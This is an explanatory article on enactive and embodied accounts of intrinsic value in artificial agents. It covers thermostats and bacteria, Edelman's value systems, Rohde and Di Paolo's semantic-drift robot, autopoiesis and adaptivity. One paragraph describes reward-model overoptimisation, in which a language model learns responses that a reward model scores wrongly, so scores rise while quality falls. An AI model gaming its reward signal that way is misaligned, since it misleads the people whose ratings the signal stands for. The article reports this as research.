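# Where Artificial Agents Could Get Values of Their Own: Enactive and Embodied Proposals

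## What would it mean for a machine to have values of its own?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its designers normally decide what it pursues, such as a room temperature, a target or a high score. Researchers in the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science, have asked whether an agent could instead have values that come from its own activity and needs. "Value" here means whatever makes one situation better or worse for an agent, so food has value for an animal, and moral principles are a special case. The enactive school holds that mind and meaning arise from the activity by which a living system maintains itself and deals with its world. Its main proposal about value, made by Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, ties the value of a situation to its effect on a process that must keep itself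 going.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic purpose

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches on the heating when the room is too cold. A homing torpedo compares its heading with the direction of a ship and steers to reduce the difference. Both devices correct their errors and reach goals, but the goals are those of the householder who wants a warm room and the navy that wants the ship sunk. If someone turns the dial down to 5 degrees, the thermostat will hold the room there just as reliably, with no consequence for the thermostat itself. The torpedo is a starker case because it is destroyed when it reaches its goal.

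A bacterium swimming towards sugar also steers by a difference, between the sugar concentration now and the concentration a moment ago. But it lives on the sugar, and if it swims the wrong way for long enough, it will die. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call this behaviour the classic example of a biological norm. The cell moves towards compounds it can metabolise and away from those that inhibit its metabolism, and whether it does this well or badly does not depend on anyone watching.

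A thermostat or a torpedo has an extrinsic purpose, which is a purpose for its maker or user. An intrinsic purpose is one that a thing has for itself, and the bacterium is the standard candidate for having one. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, warn that an observer may correctly describe a system's behaviour as goal-directed even though the goals are not the system's own. They trace the idea of intrinsic purpose to Immanuel Kant, who held that every part of an organism exists for the sake of the others and of the whole, and that the parts also produce one another. The parts of a watch serve the whole, but they do not produce one another.

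Older literature uses the same word in nearly the opposite way. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), describe the target-seeking torpedo as "intrinsically purposeful". According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict the path of an enemy aircraft. Its test for purpose is negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from a goal controls what the system does next. The torpedo passes this test, as does an amoeba following a source. A clock fails because its movement heads for no final condition, even though its makers had a purpose. A gun also fails, because it can be fired at random.

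Rosenblueth and colleagues could class animals and machines together because they chose to study only an object's inputs and outputs. The philosopher Hans Jonas, on whom the enactive writers draw heavily, objected that this choice leaves out whatever has the purpose. He observed that a feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism exists only by keeping going. A robot with a flat battery stays intact until somebody recharges it, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. Watching the torpedo and the bacterium move could not settle this dispute, because the two sides agree about the motion and disagree over whether an account of purpose should include what happens to the system when it fails.

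### Loops, rewards and artificial evolution

Embodied AI research builds intelligence from a body, usually a real or simulated robot, acting in an environment. It took shape in the late 1980s, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot does better to sense the world directly than to maintain an internal description that soon goes out of date. The field centres on the sensorimotor loop, in which the robot's movements change what its sensors pick up and a controller uses the sensor readings to set the next movement.

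Di Paolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Lenay and colleagues that shows how much the loop can contribute. A blindfolded person wears a light sensor on one forefinger and feels a touch on the skin whenever light reaches the sensor. If the wrist is held still, the person can find only the general direction of a lamp, but if it is free to move, they can also learn to perceive the lamp's distance. The signal is only on or off in both conditions, so the extra information must come from the pattern linking movement and touch.

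Many artificial agents acquire their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a number, the reward signal, scores the outcome of each action and the agent adjusts itself to collect as much reward (or as little cost) as it can over time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, otherwise AI's best-known critic, gave a clear account of the method. Dreyfus (1992) imagines a device that must learn the shortest route between two points in a city. It keeps no map. For each intersection it stores its preferred direction and an estimate, V, of the distance still to go. After travelling a distance d to the next intersection it can correct the estimate for the one it has left:

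V(here) ← V(here) + α × [d + V(next) − V(here)]

The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the device estimated it had 900 metres to go, travelled 100, and reached an intersection with an estimated 700 to go. The route now looks 800 metres long, shorter than expected, so the device becomes more likely to turn the same way next time. With α at 0.1, it also lowers its original estimate from 900 to 890. A backgammon program using related ideas played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the standard of a good human tournament player.

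In reinforcement learning, "value" is a technical term. When a device learns routes through a city, the value V of an intersection is only a forecast of total penalty or reward. Dreyfus saw it as an advantage that the learner needs no all-knowing teacher, "just feedback from the world". But a person, not the city, decided that short routes count as good by choosing distance as the quantity to reduce. If that person had told the device to increase distance, the same procedure would have taught it to keep circling the city without arriving.

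Evolutionary robotics is another way to remove the designer from the details of behaviour. The experimenter starts with a population of controllers, which are small neural networks whose connection strengths are encoded as strings of numbers. Each controller drives a robot for a trial and receives a fitness score based, for instance, on how close the robot stayed to a lamp. High scorers leave more copies in the next generation, and random mutations change some of the numbers in the copies. After many generations, the population may contain controllers that do the task in ways nobody planned, but the experimenter still chose how to score fitness. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, points out that the experimenter also decides in advance what counts as an individual for selection to work on, whereas on the enactive view an organism makes itself an individual.

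### The problem of meaning

Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that nothing matters to an AI system. A program may hold any number of facts and rules, but to use them it must determine which are relevant now. If the programmer adds labels marking relevance, then in Dreyfus's words the labels "are just more meaningless facts", and something must determine when those apply. His example is a baseball manager who replaces a batter late in a game. The computer shows that the substitute has a lower average overall, a higher one in day games, and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. More statistics will not help, because the manager has to see what sort of situation this is. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, gives the philosopher John Haugeland's blunter version, that computers don't give a damn, and explains that they have no sense of a self that experience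 could diminish or enlarge.

There are two claims here. The first is that a system to which nothing matters will not cope with open-ended situations. Dreyfus expected neural networks to fail for this reason, but he was wrong. Networks trained on a large scale now generalise across language, mathematics and programming far better than he thought likely. The second claim is that success or failure makes no difference to the system itself. Better performance does not refute this, but it removes one practical reason for caring, since engineers can evidently build capable machines without solving the problem of meaning. Kiverstein and colleagues state the problem in a way that still applies to such machines: how to engineer agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals.

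In embodied AI, a sensorimotor loop ties a robot's internal states to light, obstacles and its own movement, so the robot does not rely on detached symbols that need interpreting. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer concluded that for such an agent the grounding of symbols "is really not an issue". Ezequiel Di Paolo replied in a 2003 paper that a closed sensorimotor loop is necessary for purposeful behaviour but not sufficient. He wrote that there is "no sense other than the figurative" in which a robot cares about what it is doing.

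If we accept the earlier contrast, the torpedo shows that the loop is not enough for caring. The torpedo senses, moves and corrects itself, so if a loop were enough, it would care about ships. A more complicated loop does not obviously help either. Froese and Ziemke argue that adding a unit for motivation between the sensors and the motors only complicates the route from one to the other. Following Jonas, they think the machine lacks a "center of concern", something that could cease to exist and must act to keep existing.

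One can reject the premise. The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", has one overriding concern, which is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke regard this as metaphor. Most readers will agree with them about thermostats, but that intuition is weak support for a theory of value. Froese and Ziemke claim that meaning depends on a precarious existence, but they concede in a footnote that this does not follow by logical necessity and should be judged by how coherent the resulting theory is. Di Paolo and colleagues likewise admit that present scientific tools cannot demonstrate Jonas's view that all living things have an inner life, and that no argument will persuade readers who do not recognise such concern in themselves.

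Dreyfus accepted that embodiment mattered, but in 2007 he called embodied AI a failure. He argued that things could matter to a machine as they do to people only if its program contained a model of a body and motivations very like ours, and he thought there was no chance of building such a model. Froese and Ziemke answer that human significance is the wrong target. They argue that things matter even to bacteria, which are far simpler than people, so researchers should look for the minimal conditions under which anything matters to a system and then try to build something simple that meets them.

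### From *The Embodied Mind* to enactive AI

The enactive approach dates from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, which applied existentialism, phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience) and Buddhist psychology to cognitive science. Froese and Ziemke trace the biological side of the approach to Varela's work with Humberto Maturana in the 1970s, and acknowledge that the book largely leaves it out. *The Embodied Mind* called Brooks's robots an example of "a fully enactive approach to AI". Few enactive researchers would agree now, because those robots do nothing to produce or maintain themselves.

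During the 1990s Pfeifer gathered the working rules of embodied AI into a list of design principles. Under one of these, the value principle, the designer should give a robot motivations, in the form of feedback on its actions that it can learn from. Roboticists often did this by adding a value system, a separate part that signals how well things are going. In 1997 Brooks wondered whether the field had "missed some organizing principle of biological systems", because its robots remained less robust and flexible than insects.

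Enactive writers thought the principle lay in how living things maintain themselves. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela derived intrinsic purpose from autopoiesis, the continuous self-production of a living cell. Di Paolo and colleagues built on this to define value in general and to criticize built-in value systems, first in a technical report of April 2007 and then in a chapter of the 2010 book *Enaction*. Between those two publications, Froese and Ziemke took up the label "enactive AI", which *The Embodied Mind* had already used, and proposed two design principles. An agent would have to sustain its own identity and act against threats to it.

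### Where a value comes from, whose it is, and whether it is good

The question matters in practice to people who want AI systems to have good values. Developers now train language models to predict text, then adjust them with chosen examples and with rewards for responses that people, or models standing in for people, rate highly. The resulting dispositions can be stable and benign. But if the enactive argument is right, they are still extrinsic purposes, and more training of the same kind will not change that.

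Writers on the subject easily confuse three questions: where a value came from, whose it is now, and whether it is good. A value that came from outside an agent can still be the agent's own. An adult's honesty is her own even if her parents taught it to her. Natural selection shaped the bacterium's response to sugar, but that response helps feed the bacterium itself. So the fact that a designer gave a machine a value is not enough to show that the value is not the machine's own. Di Paolo and colleagues state two conditions when they deny autonomy to designed systems: a designer has fully specified the system's identity, and the system cannot regenerate its own constitution by its own actions. Their argument has to rest mostly on the second condition, since newborn animals did not specify themselves either.

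The absence of a designer also does little to show that a machine has values of its own. Suppose a fault resets the thermostat to 12 degrees. Nobody chose 12, and the thermostat will now keep the temperature there, but the new setting has no more to do with the thermostat's needs than the old one had. Similarly, nobody planned the behaviour of a controller produced by artificial evolution, but that only describes how the behaviour arose. It remains to be shown whether anything is at stake for the robot.

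Whether a system's values are its own is a separate question from whether they are good. A bacterium multiplying in a wound pursues its own good at the patient's expense. The thermostat in an incubator for premature babies has no stake in the temperature it keeps, but it helps keep the babies alive.

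## What happens when a robot is given a built-in value system?

A robot that learns from experience needs some way of telling good outcomes from bad ones, and many roboticists have given it a built-in value system to do this. This appeals even to people who distrust pre-programmed intelligence, because the designer supplies only a signal to steer learning, not instructions for the behaviour itself. Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, tested this approach on a simulated robot that had evolved to approach lights and to signal its own success. When they used that signal to guide further changes, the robot stopped approaching lights.

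### From a theory of the brain to a rule for robots

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman first set out his theory of neuronal group selection in 1978. It starts from two facts that are hard to reconcile with the view of the brain as a computer. Brains of the same species differ in their fine wiring far more than any engineer would tolerate in a machine, and nothing in a newborn animal's world comes labelled. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) argues that the variation is useful because selection can act on it. Development produces many varied neuronal groups, each made up of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected cells. As the animal acts, experience strengthens some connections and weakens others, so the groups involved in successful behaviour gain influence.

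Selection of this kind needs a criterion of success, and Edelman holds that evolution has built one in. He and Olaf Sporns used reaching as an example. An arm has several joints, so many combinations of movements will bring the hand to the same place, and a fixed programme of movements would have to suit every length of arm. A value system avoids this difficulty by becoming active when the hand comes close to the target, which strengthens the connections that were active just beforehand. The animal has to discover the movements but inherits the value system, which Sporns and Edelman believe arises in the embryo "as the result of evolutionary selection upon the phenotype".

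Edelman's group gave built-in values to Darwin III, a simulated stationary animal with a movable eye and a four-jointed arm. Edelman paraphrases one of these values as "seeing is better than not seeing": strong stimulation of the centre of the retina strengthens whichever connections have recently been active. With practice, the eye came to track objects without being programmed to, and the arm, which had first moved in all directions, began to go to its target. When the group removed the value networks, the behaviour no longer settled into any pattern. Darwin IV, a simulated nervous system that controlled a real wheeled machine about a metre high, learned to sort blocks by how much light they reflected, using value signals from a snout that conducted electricity. It also failed to learn when its value circuits were not working.

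Pfeifer's value principle, in the version that he and Christian Scheier published in 1999, tells designers to combine a value system of this kind with mechanisms for learning without a teacher. Barandiaran (2004), in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, gives the general form of the learning rule:

Δw = V × η × z₁ × z₂

Here Δw is the change in the strength of a connection between two neurons, z₁ and z₂ are their average activities during the action, η is a constant that sets the speed of learning, and V is the value signal. Suppose the average activities are 0.8 and 0.5, and η is 0.1. If V is 1, the connection gains 0.04, and if V is 0, it does not change, however active the neurons were. The rule uses averages because V usually arrives after the action. Barandiaran adds that in the brain, V could plausibly come from small populations of neurons that control the release of dopamine,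 noradrenaline and serotonin over wide regions.

Under this rule, the connections have no way to correct a misleading V, so learning depends on the value system being right. In a robot built for a set of tasks, Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) write, "the designer decides what will be of value for the robot". They consider why an agent should go on to learn anything more to be a deep and largely unresolved question.

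### Rutkowska's objection

The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska doubted that such systems explain as much as they seem to. Darwin III was meant to show how organised behaviour can develop without anyone specifying it beforehand. But Rutkowska (1996), in *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development*, points out that its value scheme for reaching contains an observer's description of the task, which is to get the hand to the object. The scheme fixes in advance what counts as finishing, although it does not plan movements as a goal in a classical AI program would. She asked whether this was a vestigial "ghost in the machine", borrowing Gilbert Ryle's phrase for a mind that sits inside the body and operates it. She returned to the question in a 1997 paper on value, which Rohde and Di Paolo draw on.

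Rutkowska called crediting the value scheme to evolution "buck passing", because someone must then explain how the scheme evolved. She also argued that a built-in scheme rules out behaviour that nobody thought of. Scheier and Pfeifer had built a robot that learned to tell graspable objects from pushable ones, with one value scheme for grasping and another for pushing. Human infants also slap and shake the things they pick up. The robot was physically able to slap or shake objects and might have done so by chance, but neither action could have become a habit because no value scheme would have reinforced it.

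Rutkowska also suspected that Darwin III might be tuning a skill it already had when it seemed to be learning a new one. In the 1950s Eckhard Hess fitted newly hatched chicks with prisms that shifted what they saw to one side. Over the following weeks their pecks became more tightly clustered, as ordinary chicks' pecks do, but the cluster lay to the side of the grain. Practice had sharpened a link between eye and beak that the chicks already had, without correcting their aim. Darwin III's training records look much like those of the ordinary chicks, and Rutkowska wondered how different its progress really was.

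One reply is to make the value scheme less specific, and Rutkowska herself thought that flexibility required a more general-purpose kind of value. Pfeifer and Scheier acknowledged that a very specific value system permits little flexibility, while a very general one does too little to narrow down what the robot might do. If every touch counted as good, for instance, a robot could learn to stroke an object or to smash it.

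Edelman's group went somewhat beyond fixed preferences. *Neurorobotics* (2018), a retrospective by a researcher who joined the group, describes a later robot, Darwin V, that could learn preferences and predict the value of objects. This answers part of Rutkowska's complaint. But learning guided by value still has to start from some standard that the robot did not learn, so her question about where that standard comes from remains open.

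### A signal that tracks success

Rutkowska was mainly concerned with what a value system leaves out, while Rohde and Di Paolo asked whether its signal would stay reliable even for the one task it covers. Their simulated robot is a disc with two wheels and two on/off light sensors. One sensor faces 60 degrees to the left and the other 60 degrees to the right. Each covers half of the surroundings, so a light ahead turns on both and a light directly behind turns on neither. The robot cannot tell from a single reading how far away a light is. In each trial, four to six lights appeared one after another, in random directions and at distances of 10 to 30 times the robot's diameter.

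A neural network linked the sensors to the wheels. Artificial evolution, working on populations of 30 networks, set the connection strengths and determined whether the network had additional neurons between input and output. One output neuron, the estimator, had no effect on the wheels. Its activity, E, was the value signal and was meant to rise as the robot approached the light.

The fitness score multiplied a score for seeking by a score for estimating. For seeking, Rohde and Di Paolo took the share of the initial distance that the robot had covered, averaged over the trial, and deducted a little if the robot persistently turned to one side. For estimating, they compared E with two simple guesses. E had to track the robot's closeness to the light better than a constant set at the trial's average, and changes in E had to match changes in closeness better than a forecast of no change. Because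 the scores were multiplied, a robot that was good at one task but very bad at the other scored almost nothing. They also added a thousandth of the seeking score, so that evolution had something to select for before any robot could estimate at all. The worst of a network's six trials carried about half the weight in its final score, so a robot could not succeed by doing well only occasionally.

The agent chosen for analysis was about as simple as the set-up allowed, with no neurons between input and output and hardly any internal memory. Input from the left sensor raised E and input from the right sensor lowered it. On its own, this rule amounts to saying that light on the left is good and that light on the right, or no light, is bad. Yet E tracked the robot's progress with surprising accuracy. Comparing the signal with the robot's movements explains why.

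| Sensors on | What the robot does | Signal E | When this usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drives slowly forward, bearing slightly right | About 0 | Before it has found the light |
| Right only | Turns sharply right | About 0 | Before it has found the light |
| Both | Drives almost straight, drifting right | About 0.5 | During the approach |
| Left only | Turns left | About 0.8 | In brief corrections during the approach, then constantly on arrival |

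The robot first turns right until the light comes within range of its left sensor. That sensor then stays on for the rest of the approach, so if it is off, the robot is still searching and an E of 0 is correct. During the approach, the robot keeps drifting to the right, which takes the light out of the right sensor's range. Each time, the robot swings left, the right sensor comes on again, and the robot drives on. When it arrives, it circles the light anticlockwise, which keeps the light on its left and E at its maximum.

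The straight stretches also get shorter on the way in, so three levels of output can give a gradual reading when averaged over time. If the robot spends half its time going straight and half turning left, E averages 0.65. If it goes straight only a tenth of the time, E averages 0.77.

The information about distance therefore comes from how this robot moves, much as it did for the blindfolded people who judged a lamp's distance from an on-off touch. If a robot that circles lights clockwise used the same estimator, E would be 0 on arrival.

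In one trial the last light appeared at a distance on the robot's left, and E was high immediately. Rohde and Di Paolo defend the high E as "justified optimism", since the robot was about to approach the light. That is fair for this robot, but there is a loophole, because E can be high at any distance if the light is on the left.

### Semantic drift

In the second experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo let the signal guide changes in behaviour. They froze the estimator and let evolution change only the strengths of the three connections from sensors to motors. They replaced the fitness score with the signal, E, so robots with a higher E left more copies. This stood in for the selection among neuronal groups that Edelman thinks occurs during an animal's life. Light seeking soon deteriorated, though the connections had changed only slightly. After 50 generations, the robot was moving in a large circle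 that avoided the light.

They call the process semantic drift. It runs roughly as follows:

1. At the outset the light stays on the robot's left mainly when the robot has arrived, so a high E goes with success.
2. A mutation alters the robot's turning a little, and the light now spends more time on the left alone. E goes up, and selection keeps the mutation whether or not the robot gets any closer.
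3. In the altered robot, the light is often on the left at greater distances too. The same level of E is now a poorer guide to closeness.
4. Selection continues to favour a high E, the next mutation weakens the link with closeness further, and the cycle repeats.

At the end, the estimator responds to the two sensors exactly as it did at the beginning. Only the robot's behaviour has changed, and this changes what a high signal indicates. The robot cannot detect the problem because E is its only measure of success.

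Rohde and Di Paolo also noticed that robots evolved for both tasks were worse at finding lights than robots evolved for seeking alone. They suspected that the movements that made estimating easier were slower at reaching the light. To test this, they started with robots that already sought lights well, then evolved the ability to estimate. In some runs the seeking behaviour stayed fixed, and in others it could keep evolving. They expected the second group to do better, because those robots could adjust their movements to make their progress easier to judge. But on average the robots with fixed behaviour scored higher on both tasks. When behaviour could change, good solutions appeared but were repeatedly lost, apparently because small changes in movement were enough to spoil the estimate. This is awkward for a value system meant to guide learning, because learning changes behaviour.

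Another variant bears on how neuroscientists identify value systems. Edelman's theory draws support from groups of cells in the brain stem and limbic system that are active during important events and modulate connections in the cortex. Rohde and Di Paolo evolved robots in which the estimator could send signals to other neurons. In some of these robots, light seeking came to depend on the estimator, but it only passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the robot turn left. An experimenter recording from the estimator would have found that its activity rose with success and might well have called it a value system.

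### How much one small robot can show

Rohde and Di Paolo analysed a single agent in detail. They chose it partly for its simplicity, though its way of estimating was the one that evolved most often. Their test also differed from learning in a brain. A learning rule like the one above strengthens connections that were active during the action that led to the value signal, whereas artificial evolution tries random changes and keeps whatever raises the signal, which may find loopholes more efficiently. The task also required no learning during the robot's lifetime, and they acknowledged that follow-up experiments would need one that did.

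The estimator had evolved alongside one way of moving and had never needed to work with any other. Di Paolo and colleagues call its failure "hardly surprising". If the robot had carried a range finder and used the negative of the measured distance as its signal, tuning the connections to raise that signal would have made it better at seeking light. Semantic drift occurs only when a signal's accuracy depends on the behaviour the signal is changing. The simulation shows that such signals can arise and can look reliable until someone uses them, but it does not show how common they are.

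Rohde and Di Paolo grant that a designer can prevent drift by making the set-up rigid enough. Their example is a robot that Paul Verschure and colleagues built in 1995 to study conditioning, in which a value system successfully guided learning. The robot's range of behaviour was narrow, and its value signal kept the same meaning throughout. They object that a living body constantly renews its material, so a biological theory must explain how one part of the body is exempt from change. This is a reasonable demand to make of Edelman, but much less of a concern for an engineer whose robot has fixed wiring.

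They go further and call an "embodied value system" a contradiction in terms. They argue that a signal integrated into behaviour will drift, and that one protected from drift is no longer embodied. That conclusion is too strong, because a value signal has to stay accurate only over the range of behaviour that learning produces. The signal in Verschure's robot did so over a small range, and experiments could test whether a value system can do so over a wide one.

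Developers of language models face a related problem. They often train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well. If they carry this too far, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, because the language model starts producing responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. As with the light-seeker, the behaviour has changed while the part that scores it has not. A common precaution is to penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, a milder version of holding the robot's seeking behaviour fixed. But a reward model scores the response itself, so its score is right or wrong regardless of which system wrote the response, whereas the right output for the robot when a light is on its left depends on how the robot moves. Developers can also retrain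 the reward model on people's ratings of the new responses, but an animal has no such ratings to learn from.

### Signals from the body

The light-seeker's value signal drifted because it tracked the light only through the robot's habits. A signal that measures something inside the body, such as battery voltage, looks safer. The battery's chemistry links voltage to charge however the robot drives, so a change in behaviour that raises the voltage will normally keep the battery charged, and the cycle that ruined the light-seeker would not start. Some researchers compute reward from bodily needs for related reasons. Di Paolo had earlier used a robot with no separate value system, whose neurons regulate their own activity.

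Many signals in animals are only indirectly tied to what the body needs, though. Di Paolo and colleagues mention a bacterium that swims towards saccharin as it would towards sugar. Its response reliably leads it to nourishment only in surroundings where the substances that attract it are food.

A bodily signal can also mislead because the body's needs vary. Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) point out that food gives a hungry animal great pleasure, but the pleasure fades as the animal fills up and sometimes turns into displeasure. A value system that scored every mouthful alike would keep a full animal eating. This is fairly easy to fix, because hunger comes and goes in a regular way, and evolution or a designer can make the signal depend on it.

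Unprecedented changes are harder to provide for. Di Paolo and colleagues describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug over the course of an illness. In time the patient can survive a dose that would kill most people, and would die without the drug. If an inherited module had classed the drug as poison, it might still measure the concentration in the blood accurately, but the classification would now be wrong because the drug's effect on survival has changed. Di Paolo and colleagues count this as semantic drift too, although the cause is a change in the body and behaviour need not be involved.

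A module that measured something closer to survival would have to take more of the body into account, and the more it took into account, the less it would resemble a separate module. Whether the next dose will keep this patient alive, for example, depends on the patient's whole metabolism. Di Paolo and colleagues compare locating value in a separate module to saying that a car's speed is in the gas pedal.

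Rohde and Di Paolo also have an argument that does not depend on drift. If a module in the brain could make things good for an animal, a mutation in the module could make poison good. Such a mutation might lead the animal to seek poison, but the poison would still kill it. Edelman could accept this and still study value systems, which they agree exist in living things and matter for adaptation. But he would have to treat the module as a more or less reliable detector of what is good for the animal, and look elsewhere for what makes those things good.

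## How can value arise from a system keeping itself going?

Enactive researchers trace what is good for an organism to the way it maintains itself. Their theory combines Kant's account of organisms, Jonas's philosophy of metabolism and a definition of the living cell from the 1970s. Di Paolo later added an account of how a cell avoids death.

### Natural purposes and metabolism

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning that it is "both cause and effect of itself", as Weber and Varela (2002) translate him in *Life after Kant*. His example was a tree, which produces its leaves and also depends on them, since stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. By contrast, he rejected claims that one natural thing exists as a means to another, such as the claim that rivers exist so that people can travel by boat, because nothing in nature shows that anybody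 intended this.

Kant held that human beings cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but he left open whether organisms really have purposes. He also thought that no future Newton would explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. Many later biologists have described organisms "as if" they had goals, treating this as a convenient way of talking that a causal description will eventually replace. Weber and Varela want to show that organisms' purposes are real.

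Enactive proposals draw on Jonas, who started from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, an organism must constantly replace its matter or die. A waterfall also keeps its shape while water passes through it, but the rock gives it that shape. An organism has to build its own form out of what it takes in. Jonas called this condition needful freedom. An organism is free in that it does not depend on any particular atoms, and needy because it must always find more.

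Jonas thought that concern arises because an organism can fail to do what keeps it in existence. He also argued that people know from their own experience what it is to want to go on living and, being organisms themselves, can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Readers who reject that inference can accept everything Jonas wrote about metabolism and still doubt that survival matters to the bacterium.

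### From self-production to purpose

Jonas had no exact account of how a thing produces itself. Humberto Maturana and Varela, two biologists working in Santiago, Chile, provided one in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis. In Varela's later wording, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and the components must meet two conditions:

1. They continuously regenerate the network that produces them.
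2. They make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

In a living cell, enzymes drive the reactions that produce more enzymes and membrane molecules. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together for these reactions to continue. If the membrane dissolves, the enzymes drift apart and the cell stops making membrane. A car factory also produces components, but they go into cars, not the factory. A candle flame is more like a cell because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does not build a boundary around itself.

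The definition fits single cells best. Weber and Varela deny that a many-celled animal is simply a larger autopoietic system, because its organisation follows different principles. They hold that it inherits the autonomy of its cells and has its own identity through its nervous system, but they leave the argument for this to other works.

Neither condition mentions purpose, and Maturana and Varela originally kept purpose out of their theory. Weber and Varela brought it in with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

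1. By producing itself, a cell becomes an individual distinct from its surroundings.
2. Its activity consists in keeping that individual in existence, so it has a purpose that nobody gave it.
3. It can achieve this purpose only by exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings, where some events will help it and others will harm it.
4. These events therefore acquire a significance for the cell, as things to approach or avoid.

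Enactive writers call a cell's evaluation of what happens to it sense-making. Varela's example is sucrose, which a chemist can describe completely without mentioning food. In his view, it has no significance as food until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. Weber and Varela distinguish an organism's environment, meaning its physical surroundings, from its world, meaning those surroundings as they matter to the organism. The bacterium's world still depends on physical facts, because sucrose nourishes the cell only if the molecule can cross its membrane and take part in its chemistry.

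Most of the difficulty lies in the second step. Weber and Varela write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", but the definition of autopoiesis requires only that the network regenerate itself. One can describe that as a loop of causes without adding that the loop has a purpose, and they acknowledge that most biochemists do so. They reply that a point of view comes into existence along with the individual, relying on Jonas's appeal to experience. Critics deny that a self-maintaining process is enough to establish a purpose, and *Living systems* makes this objection too.

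### Closure, precariousness and the definition of value

Autopoiesis is a chemical notion, so Di Paolo and colleagues use operational closure to state the theory more generally. A system is operationally closed if each of its processes depends on other processes in the same system. Such a system can still exchange material with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in sugar and releases waste.

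They also require the processes to be precarious, meaning that each would stop if the processes supporting it stopped. The upkeep of a cell membrane is precarious because it depends on a supply of new molecules from inside the cell. A robot's metal casing keeps its shape with the power off, so it does not depend on the robot's activity in this way.

According to Di Paolo and colleagues, a closed network of precarious processes generates an identity, a recognisable unit that lasts only as long as the network keeps working. Froese and Ziemke call the capacity to produce and maintain such an identity constitutive autonomy.

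Di Paolo and colleagues define the value of a situation as how much it affects the viability of a self-sustaining, precarious process that generates an identity. A system is viable while it is within the range of states in which it can continue to exist. On this definition, a situation can have value only *for* some system, so a puddle of sugar water has no value until something depends on it. Value also comes in degrees, because a situation can affect viability a little or a lot.

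The requirement of precariousness ensures that something is at stake for the system, which rules out the thermostat. A robot that drives itself to a charger is a harder case. Driving uses up charge and charging requires driving, so each activity would eventually stop without the other. But the two activities do not produce the robot's motors, wheels or battery, which remain when both have stopped. Di Paolo and colleagues regard it as an open question which processes other than metabolism can generate values.

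### Adaptivity

A system either meets the two conditions for autopoiesis or it does not, so a starving cell with a minute to live meets them as fully as a well-fed one. If conserving autopoiesis were the only standard, a hungry or ill cell would be doing fine until it died. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) deals with this problem by adding a further requirement, adaptivity.

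Di Paolo defines adaptivity as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings when it comes close enough to the limit of viability. The system must distinguish tendencies that lead towards the limit from those that lead away from it, and act accordingly. As a result, it must turn a dangerous tendency into a safe one, or at least bring it closer to being safe, so that the system does not reach the limit while still heading outwards.

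Two hypothetical cells must each keep their energy store between 0 and 10 units. At 0 a cell's reactions stop, and above 10 it bursts. Normal upkeep uses 1 unit a minute. Each cell has a store of 3 and no sugar within reach.

The first cell is merely robust, meaning that it can withstand some disturbances. With a store of 8, it could lose 5 units at once and survive. But it behaves the same way whether its store is 8 or 3, and whether the store is rising or falling. Its store drops to 2, then 1, then 0, and the cell dies after three minutes.

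The second cell is adaptive. It satisfies the first clause because it has a mechanism that responds when the store is low and falling, and would not respond in the same way if the store were low but rising. The cell stops growing, which cuts its total use to 0.5 units a minute even while it swims. The store still falls towards 0, but half as fast. After two minutes, with 2 units left, the cell reaches some sugar, takes in 1.5 units a minute and goes back to using 1. The store now rises by 0.5 units a minute, so the dangerous tendency has become a safe one. The slower fall and then the rise satisfy the second clause.

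The example also shows why sugar has no fixed value. A 1-unit dose gives a cell another minute to live if it takes the cell from 3 to 4, but kills the cell if it takes it from 9.5 to 10.5. The sugar is chemically identical in both cases, but its effect on viability depends on the cell's state.

The first cell would also have gained a minute from the sugar, so sugar was good for it by the definition above, but the cell had no way of registering this. Di Paolo and colleagues hold that autopoiesis is enough for things to be good or bad for a cell, but that only an adaptive cell makes sense of its situation. This amends Weber and Varela, who had derived sense-making from self-production alone. Di Paolo and colleagues also distinguish cells that only adjust their internal workings, such as a sulphur bacterium surviving without oxygen in marine sediment, from cells that act on their surroundings.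 Only the second kind count as agents, and a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is a minimal example.

Adaptivity alone is not enough to give a system values of its own. A robot that monitors its battery and heads for a charger when the level is falling would count as adaptive if we treated an empty battery as its limit of viability. Froese and Ziemke therefore also require constitutive autonomy, so that the limit concerns the system's own existence and not just a reading that the designer wants to keep within range.

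### Where the limits come from

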